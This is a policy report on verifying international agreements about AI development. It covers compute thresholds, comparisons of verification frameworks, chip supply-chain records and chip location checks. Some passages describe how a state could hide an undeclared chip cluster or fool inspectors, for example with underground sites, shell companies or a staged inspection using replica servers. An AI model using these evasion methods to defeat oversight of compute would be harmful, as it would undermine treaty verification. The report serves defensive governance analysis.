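# What can be observed at each stage of AI development: verification targets and their signatures

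## What must an AI agreement check, and what counts as evidence?

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. International inspectors have done this work on nuclear material for decades. For AI, verification is still at the research stage, but the research is fairly active. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty, and other groups have published their own drafts or studied how states might police them. Most of this work concerns *frontier AI*, which the UN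 Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

Governments worry mainly about what an AI system can do, but nobody can photograph or weigh an ability. Anyone checking a promise about AI therefore has to reason from the traces left by the machines, buildings, people and money behind the system. It helps to know first how developers make such a system.

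### From chip to working system

The process starts with *chips*. Frontier developers use AI accelerators, processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Researchers count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. AI chips are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues) and come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

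Owners install the chips in *facilities*, which are data centres with a large electricity supply, cooling equipment and fast networks that let thousands of chips work on one problem. Developers use these facilities to train models, which are very large sets of numbers. In a *training run*, a program shows the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Developers call the long first phase pre-training. A shorter phase, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems.

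A model's training *data* consists of text, computer code, images and, in many cases, the output of earlier models. Training produces the *weights*, the final values of the model's internal numbers. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, which is why the theft of weights matters so much to developers and governments.

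Running a model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses much the same chips as training. A model in use, whether by the public or inside the company that made it, is a *deployment*. The last thing to check is the system's *capabilities*, such as writing software, finding security holes or giving useful help with a biological weapon. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate.

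The seven layers (chips, facilities, training runs, data, weights, deployments and capabilities) differ in how long they stay available to an inspector. Chips and buildings are *stocks*, which persist, so an inspector who arrives a year late can still count them. A training run is an *event*. Once it ends, the same chips are used for other work, and an inspector has to rely on records made at the time.

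### The vocabulary of checking

A *verification target* is a thing or activity about which one party makes a claim that others want to check. Suppose a state joins an agreement and reports that it has a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which it uses only to serve existing models to customers. This report is a *declaration*, the state's own statement of what it has or does. It covers two targets, the stock of chips and their use, which need quite different evidence.

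A *signature* is an observable trace that a target leaves. This data centre's signatures include a heavy, nearly constant draw of electricity, the invoices for its chips, and the heat from its cooling plant.

Two further terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. *Correctness* means that what a party declared is true. If a state declares 20,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 20,000 there, they have confirmed correctness for that site. *Completeness* means that the party declared everything it should have. If the same state keeps another 10,000 chips in a converted warehouse that it did not declare, the count at the first site will still match, but the declaration will be incomplete. Inspectors cannot establish completeness by examining only what a party chooses to show them.

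Another source of evidence is *national technical means*, which are satellites, signals interception and other intelligence tools that a state can use without the permission of the state it is observing. For AI, an example would be a satellite image of large cooling towers beside a building far too small to need them in ordinary use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count satellite surveillance among the methods that a state can use unilaterally, while drones and aircraft need access to the other side's airspace.

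Roughly, a signature counts as evidence for a claim if it would look different were the claim false. The steady electricity draw of our data centre is decent evidence about the number of chips, since 40,000 of them running hard would draw about twice as much. It is weak evidence about what the chips are doing, because training, inference and cryptocurrency mining can all keep a building busy around the clock. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that inspectors could classify a chip's work from power readings alone when a well-resourced state is trying to fool them. They put more weight on access. For example, a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors could re-run a sample of those jobs in a facility that both sides trust.

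People are also a source of evidence. An engineer who worked on a secret training run can describe it long after the meter readings are gone, and Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective across a wide range of claims. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the location or size of a computing site, may expose other strategic information, so a state that is complying may still refuse an inspection.

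### Compute thresholds

Most draft agreements limit computing power, or *compute*, rather than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects made by a small number of firms, so inspectors can count them and governments can withhold them. The drafts set a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation above which the agreement bans or monitors an activity.

The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) measures how much computation a training run used. Each operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation.

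Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that four set numerical thresholds. The thresholds for banning training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the lowest, and would also require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would ban runs above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would both ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licensing from 10²⁵.

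A gap of that size reflects disagreement about how cautious to be under uncertainty. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from a fixed amount of computation. A fixed limit will therefore become less strict over time. But a very low limit would block training at scales developers already use. They estimate that two models released in 2025, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Nobody could train another model on that scale under the strictest draft, whereas a ban at 10²⁷ would let a licensed developer use two hundred times as much computation as gpt-oss-120B took.

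A cap on the total compute for one training run does not stop developers from improving an existing model through post-training or finding better algorithms. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues would set a separate ban on post-training at 10²³ FLOP. To limit algorithmic progress, the draft also restricts some kinds of research, though research is far harder to observe than a building full of chips.

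### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

A threshold in FLOP is of no use to an inspector until somebody turns it into machines, time and electricity. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume that an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each. Then:

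10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. A developer can use 2.9 million chip-days by running 100,000 chips for 29 days or 10,000 chips for 289 days, if the chips never stop and a larger cluster is as efficient as a smaller one. Neither condition holds exactly in practice.

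At an assumed 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip, its share of the server and network, and cooling, the larger cluster draws about 130 megawatts (MW) and the smaller one about 13 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 100 MW and 10 MW. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the whole run uses about 90 gigawatt-hours on either cluster. A developer who wants to be less conspicuous can lower the power draw by taking longer, but this doesn't reduce the total energy used.

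The same arithmetic, applied to each proposed ban, gives the following.

| Total computation | Who would ban training above it | Chip-days | 1,000 chips (1.3 MW) | 10,000 chips (13 MW) | 100,000 chips (130 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 29,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 290,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | none of the four | 2.9 million | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
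| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 29 million | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The choice of threshold determines what inspectors have to look for. Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ within a year would take roughly 100,000 H100s and the electricity supply of a large industrial plant. A ban at 10²⁴ could be broken in a month with a thousand chips drawing about 1.3 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW.

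This is presumably why some drafts also limit the size of a cluster. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in under three weeks. Miotti and colleagues would cap a cluster's speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, and Aguirre at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. On that reading, Miotti's speed cap would constrain developers long before the limit on total computation, since 10,000 chips take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

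These figures depend on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the 10²⁶ run needs 3.9 million chip-days, and at 60% it needs 1.9 million. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the run would need fewer megawatts but the same number of H100-equivalents. The number format also matters. In estimating training costs, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which a chip performs more operations per second than in higher-precision formats. A treaty would have to specify which operations count, or two honest parties could report different totals for the same run.

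### Where the diplomacy stands

No treaty contains any of these bans. The United States and China, whose participation Scher and colleagues regard as essential, began with a far more modest agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts.

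Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement, as an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) notes. It classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that for the incident channel, each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Such a notice would be a declaration in the sense used above, and neither side has agreed to let the other check whether it is correct and complete.

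The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had listed sharing good practice in testing advanced models among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On AI, the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's call for more communication and coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor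 compliance. On the same trip, Trump declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 3 December, The Korea Times's *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a fourth meeting between the two presidents was days away.

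## How do published frameworks divide AI development into things to verify?

A compute threshold sets how much computation is too much, but inspectors also need to know which objects, records and people to check. Since 2023, researchers have published several frameworks that divide this job into parts. Some classify the methods available to an inspector, while others classify the claims a state makes, the agreements it might sign, or the ways control over chips can be lost. An inspectorate that plans its work from one framework will tend to neglect whatever that framework leaves out.

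### Why they start from chips

Much of this work goes back to two papers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for controlling compute on four properties. Compute is *detectable*, because large training runs need a lot of equipment and power. It is *excludable*, meaning a government can keep somebody from getting it, for example by refusing an export licence for chips. It is *quantifiable*, because people can count chips and operations. Its supply is also *concentrated*. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks besides TSMC's factories: one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

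The procedure for checking is slightly older. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the chip activity logs and sample re-runs described earlier, as well as tracking chips from the factory onwards. The later frameworks reuse all three ideas.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) tests the choice of compute by comparing the resources AI needs on how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. High-end chips do fairly well on both counts. Algorithms for large-scale AI are about as specialised, but they occupy almost no space. Power stations are easy to find, but everybody uses electricity. An inspector who counts chips therefore has to look into fewer unrelated activities than one who tracks any other resource.

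Training compute can be counted, but Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for it. None of them has set up an independent technical means of checking those figures.

### What each framework sorts

Two of the frameworks are essentially lists of methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the permission they require. Five need none from the state under suspicion: remote sensing (satellite and infrared images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, require chip makers to change their products.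 This order helps diplomats because it separates what a government can do before any treaty exists from what it would have to negotiate. All ten methods are meant to detect either an unauthorised data centre or an unauthorised training run.

Ansari groups 20 hardware mechanisms by function: monitoring what chips do, verifying claims about it, and enforcing limits. Each is rated on a four-point scale: "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Some mechanisms get two ratings because feasibility depends on the opponent. For example, software that detects AI training from a cluster's power, network and processor use has reached 95% accuracy on one dataset. Ansari calls it deployable where the data centre's operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

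Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, start with claims and then turn to methods. Scher and Thiergart picked three policy goals: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model evaluation is authentic. An evaluation is authentic if the model that inspectors tested is the one the developer trains or uses. They chose these goals mainly to show the range of available methods, so the three are not meant as a complete list of what a treaty must check.

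Baker and colleagues do aim at completeness. They started from the IAEA's tests of correctness and completeness and arrived at four subgoals, such that a state which meets all four cannot have broken the rules with large-scale compute. Take again the state that declares 20,000 H100s, used only to serve existing models. A verifier would need to establish that:

- the declared use is accurate, i.e. the chips really did run those models on those requests;
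- the declared use is permitted, for instance because the models passed whatever safety tests the agreement requires;
- the declared chips had no undeclared use, such as a training run squeezed into idle hours;
- the state has no undeclared chips on a scale that would matter.

Accuracy corresponds to what the IAEA calls correctness, and the two claims about undeclared uses and undeclared chips together make up completeness. Permission is added to these because a declaration can be correct and complete and still describe something forbidden, such as a model trained on prohibited biological data.

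Baker and colleagues describe six "verification layers" for establishing these four claims. These layers are families of methods, unrelated to the seven layers of AI development. The on-chip layer would use security features inside AI chips to sign records of the work done. Two off-chip layers use separate devices. One uses network taps to sample the data passing between chips, and the other uses analog sensors to measure things like power draw, alongside trusted machines that re-run some of the declared work. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence activities. In principle, each layer covers all four claims on its own, so states could combine layers in case one fails. In practice, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical layers until much more research is done. They also warn that today's chips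 may be too insecure for the on-chip layer. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start with the agreement itself. They distinguish five types of agreement, in which states transfer knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies or regulate AI. The type of agreement determines what needs checking. For example, two states that fund a joint research centre have little reason to search each other's warehouses, and Harack and colleagues judge that such pooling is verifiable today. They rate the verifiability of rules on computation in data centres as "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons move only from "very limited" to "limited".

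Koopmanschap and Barten organize their framework around chips. Its three parts build on the grouping in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A monitored facility may start to break the rules ("escape"), newly made chips may never reach a monitored facility ("uncontrolled acquisition"), or existing chips may stay out of sight ("hidden capacity"). They rate each measure by its *enforcement breaking point*, the scale of violation below which it stops working. This assessment is purely technical and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

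| Framework | Unit of classification | Layers covered | Layers left out | How it rates feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods, by access needed | Chips, facilities, training runs | Deployments and weights; data and capabilities appear only in passing | Amount of further research needed, in three grades |
| Scher and Thiergart | Three policy goals | Chips, facilities, training runs, capabilities | Data; weights and deployments have no goal of their own | Rough feasibility and development time for each method |
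| Baker and colleagues | Four subgoals, six verification layers | All seven, for large-scale compute | Work on less than thousands of chips | Strengths, weaknesses and unsolved problems of each verification layer |
| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement | Depends on the agreement; mainly chips, facilities, training runs and deployments | None outright | Verifiable today, and after five years of effort |
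| Koopmanschap and Barten | Three ways in which control fails | Chips, facilities, training runs | Data, weights, deployments and capabilities | Scale at which a measure stops working |
| Ansari | Twenty hardware mechanisms, by function | Chips, facilities, training runs | Data, weights and capabilities as targets in their own right | Four points, from deployable to speculative |

Every row includes chips, facilities and training runs. The layers nearer to a finished system, from data to capabilities, are covered in less detail, except by Baker and colleagues, who treat models, data and code as the main subject of the rules. They treat compute as the way to find out which of these a state has used, so that inspectors can test them.

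### An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100s in a converted warehouse. By the earlier arithmetic, the chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold of the second-strictest proposed ban, in about a month. The frameworks differ noticeably in what they advise a verifier to do about it.

Wasil and colleagues consider how a verifier could find an unauthorised data centre. The verifier would study infrared images, look for unexplained electricity use and compare the country's chip imports with the needs of its declared sites. A strong enough suspicion could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They also describe how the state might avoid detection by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, putting the cluster inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, or buying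 the chips through shell companies. Chips made domestically would not appear in customs data. Ordinary data centre inspections are of little help because inspectors visit only the sites they know about.

Scher and Thiergart would count chips rather than rely on this search, because they expect covert data centres to be hard to find and think that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one. If factory and sales records show that 100,000 chips went to a country and inspectors can account for 90,000, the verifier knows that 10,000 are missing, but not where they are. This only works if the records are good, and they are worst for chips that changed hands before the agreement began.

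Baker and colleagues classify the warehouse as an undeclared cluster. They also distinguish a free-standing cluster from one inside a known data centre, which is sensible because the two call for different checks. To guard against a concealed room in a declared building, inspectors could check the design and visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. For the warehouse, they would use custody records that follow chips from manufacture to destruction, or hardware that stops working unless somebody renews its licence. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would work for both. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, since a state can evade them. These can still help because evasion requires more people. Their example is an underwater data centre, which would be hidden from satellites but would probably involve one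 of the few companies that know how to build one, adding potential informants.

Koopmanschap and Barten would want to know when the chips were made. If the chips left the factory after the agreement took effect, control over acquisition has failed and the remedy lies in the supply chain. If they are older, the verifier has to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to become unreliable at roughly 10,000 chips, an estimate that rests on a single open study. If the state is actively concealing the site, they do not think anyone could rule out its existence even at ten times that size. They estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner, a hundred times the number in the warehouse. Once found, the cluster would be either monitored or dismantled.

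Neither of the two remaining frameworks has a separate heading for the warehouse. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence services to find it, which they say limit a state's ability to get away with an incomplete declaration. Their main technical proposals (security features in chips, devices on the network, and a neutral data centre where both sides can run tests) apply only to hardware that inspectors have already examined. Their "yes" for data centre rules in five years' time therefore depends on intelligence work to find anything a state fails to declare. The most mature mechanism in Ansari's list is the billing data that cloud companies already collect, which does not cover privately owned chips in a warehouse. Power monitoring might detect them. Chips that counted their own operations would be better, but Ansari notes that they exist only as proposals.

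### Do existing proposals neglect hidden sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten used their three-part scheme to sort the measures in the eight proposals they compared: the four drafts that set thresholds, and the papers by Wasil, by Scher and Thiergart, by Baker and by Harack. They found that the proposals focus mostly on sites already under monitoring and less on new or hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list 15 kinds of measure for checking compliance at monitored facilities, 11 for controlling new chips and 8 for finding hidden capacity. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include none of the measures for finding hidden capacity.

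The size of the imbalance partly reflects how Koopmanschap and Barten group measures. They count visual and infrared satellite images as one measure but list cameras and on-site inspectors separately. In their tables, a typical search measure appears in about as many proposals as a typical measure for monitored sites, slightly under four of eight. This suggests that few search methods exist, and that researchers are as willing to propose them as any others. Koopmanschap and Barten also list whistleblowers only under hidden capacity, although Baker and colleagues would use them to check every kind of claim. Counting whistleblowers in all three parts would make the shortage of measures for hidden capacity look worse by comparison.

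The gap still exists, and it matters most for the drafts that contain bans, because a ban without any means of finding secret sites binds only the states that report honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should work only on detection. Progress there may be harder than on the other two problems.

### When a change of categories changes the answer

The frameworks largely agree. All of them treat AI chips as the best thing to track, nearly all combine several methods because any single one can fail, and those that consider hostile states accept that checking computation in detail requires access that only the inspected state can give. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because few people wrote them. Miles Brundage is a co-author of the papers by Sastry, Baker and Harack, and Aaron Scher worked on the treaty draft and the Harack report as well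 as his paper with Thiergart. Consumer graphics cards are a shared weak spot. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis.

The disagreements mostly come from how each framework defines its categories. Wasil and colleagues compare a set of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, which encourages a verifier to add methods. Baker and colleagues instead consider which claim a cheat would choose to violate. If a regime would catch a false report about training 90% of the time and a misuse of declared chips 80% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, a state that wants to cheat will hide a cluster. The regime is then about 20% effective, and adding or improving methods helps only if they make a hidden cluster easier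 to detect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might spread a violation, with some hidden chips and some unreported hours at declared sites. As a safeguard, they suggest setting the limit for each claim at, for example, half the overall limit.

Whether hidden clusters are the weak point also depends on how a framework groups chips. Baker and colleagues put new and old chips under one claim, that no undeclared cluster exists, and conclude that several verification layers could in time establish it. Koopmanschap and Barten split that claim in two. Tracking new chips then looks manageable, because so few factories make them, while finding old ones looks close to hopeless when the clusters are small. I think the split is more informative because it shows that the difficulty lies in the chips already in circulation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge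 for custody records, but this is easy to miss under a single heading. The split also shows why the starting date matters, since if control over new chips holds, the search for old ones is needed only when the agreement begins.

The unit of size has a similar effect. Baker and colleagues count chips with a single owner as one cluster, even if they are spread across many sites, so dividing the 10,000 chips among ten buildings would not change their classification. Koopmanschap and Barten, who measure how visible a facility is, would see ten sites of 1,000 chips each, all well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Baker and colleagues set their lower limit at thousands of chips, but they suggest that a practical regime might start at hundreds of thousands, because frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. The warehouse would fall below that higher threshold,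 even if it were easy to find.

Feasibility ratings also differ less than they seem to. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy in sufficient numbers, or five and a half to eight years in all. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they would build on security features that some chips already have and on separate devices attached to the network, which they think might take as little as several months to design and install. Baker and colleagues also include people, so a state that wants some assurance next year could begin with whistleblowers and interviews. Harack and colleagues agree that this would be quick to set up but doubt that an agreement should rest on it alone.

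## How can AI chips be followed from factory to data centre?

Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can compare the chips they find with the number that companies made and sold. Firms already keep many of the production and sales records needed for this comparison, for quality control, warranties, tax and customs. However, these records are spread across dozens of companies in different countries, and they become less complete as a chip moves away from the factory.

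### The trail one accelerator leaves

The table follows one Nvidia H100 from silicon wafer to scrap. The rows on sale and installation rely on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which studies how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could check on chips abroad.

| Step | Record or trace | Who holds it |
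|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Numbered wafers, machine logs, quarterly reports on certain customers | TSMC; BIS receives the reports |
| High-bandwidth memory | Numbered memory stacks and delivery notes | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Packaging | Record linking one processor to its memory stacks | TSMC |
| Testing | Test result, serial number, a cryptographic key unique to the chip | The testing plant and Nvidia |
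| Server assembly | List of the serial numbers in each server | Builders such as Dell or Super Micro |
| Sale and export | Invoice, end-use statement, waybill, electronic export filing | Seller and carrier; BIS, US customs and the Census Bureau can see the filing |
| Installation | Delivery receipt, rack map, inventory log | The data centre's owner |
| Resale | A second invoice, sometimes a second customs filing | Reseller and buyer, often abroad |
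| Scrapping | Fault report or warranty return, sometimes nothing | The owner, and Nvidia if the chip goes back |

A handful of companies hold the records of chips up to server assembly. After that, customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders, or through a few large distributors, which usually sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they know it intends to divert the chips, though US rules forbid them from deliberately avoiding that knowledge. Foreign resellers are liable too, but checking their books generally requires their governments' cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks work mainly against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, since documents can be forged.

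Owners are seldom required to record which chips they hold. BIS knows how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many are in its data centre today. It requires inventory logs only from "Data Center Validated End Users", a class of pre-approved foreign sites, which also report twice a year.

An owner could falsely report a missing chip as failed, but normal failure rates limit how often this excuse is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 20,000 H100s would lose about 90 a year, so a claim of 1,000 failures would need explaining. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

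### What an inspector can count at the source

The supply chain is narrowest at ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and the three memory makers. TSMC also joins processors to their memory, so an inspectorate with access to its plants and to the memory makers could count most new accelerators before they reach customers.

An H100 processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63. Each finished H100 also needs five working stacks of memory. A batch of 10,000 therefore uses at least 160 wafers and 50,000 memory stacks.

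Some processors on every wafer are defective, and the share that works, called the yield, is a trade secret. A factory could hide output by understating its yield. If it reported 70% while achieving 80%, it would have about six undeclared processors per wafer, and 1,600 wafers would supply a secret cluster of 10,000. But those processors are of little use for AI without memory. If the memory makers were honest, their records would show 50,000 more memory stacks delivered than the declared chips could have used, so an inspector with both sets of records can detect a false report in one of them.

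Customer names are less reliable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC came under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, the Chinese company that US controls were meant to cut off. An accurate count at the factory is therefore not enough, because the inspector also has to know who is behind each order.

### Chips made in China

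Counting chips at foreign suppliers misses those that China makes itself. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's Ascend AI processors on older lithography machines that need more steps to print comparable circuits. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing power and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. Foreign memory has been one of the harder parts to replace. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next Ascend processors would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, which is built from stacks of DRAM chips. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT aims to have 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

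Foreign records will probably leave out a growing share of China's chips as the country buys fewer from abroad. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to count the chips made there. Aarne and Petrie's proposed international registry therefore lists chip factories and chipmaking machines as well as chips and data centres, with random visits to check that no production line is making unregistered chips. Without such visits, the machines are the best clue available from abroad. The toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and a toolmaker that services its machines knows which ones are still running. An earlier version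 of the Match Act, a bill before Congress, would have barred foreign firms from servicing restricted tools in China, which would also have cut off this information. Eastland reports that the current version requires them to get US permission instead.

### Confirming where a chip is

The established method is on-site inspection. The owner sends an inventory and a rack map in advance, and inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample. This establishes whether the sampled chips are there that day, provided they are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they staged an inspection with non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment runs, and suggest using a powered-on chip's built-in key to verify its identity.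 Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live footage.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that needs no site visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If the registry lists 100,000 chips in a country and 10,000 of them have gone elsewhere, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips were missing, BIS would need about 3,000 requests for similar confidence. The method assumes that nobody can bring a missing chip back before the deadline, and it cannot find chips that were never in the registry.

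*Signal delay* allows more frequent checks. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away.

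A slow answer is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since congestion or a roundabout route also adds delay. Evaders can manipulate network routes, and anyone who took over a landmark could falsify its timings. The method also cannot locate a chip packed in a crate. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, compares the accuracy of Nvidia's version to that of IP geolocation, the technique websites use to guess a visitor's location, which can usually identify a country but not a building. The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

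| Method | What a passed check establishes | Maturity | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inspection | The sampled chips are in this building today | In use | BIS already inspects; the pending Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits |
| Registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Proposed; partial records exist | No general duty to register; logs required from pre-approved foreign sites |
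| Random return request | The chip was within a day or two's shipping | Untried for export controls | No programme |
| Signal delay | The chip is in roughly the right country or region | Prototype on the H100; early commercial software | Nvidia requires its software from some customers; the pending act would accept the method without demanding it |

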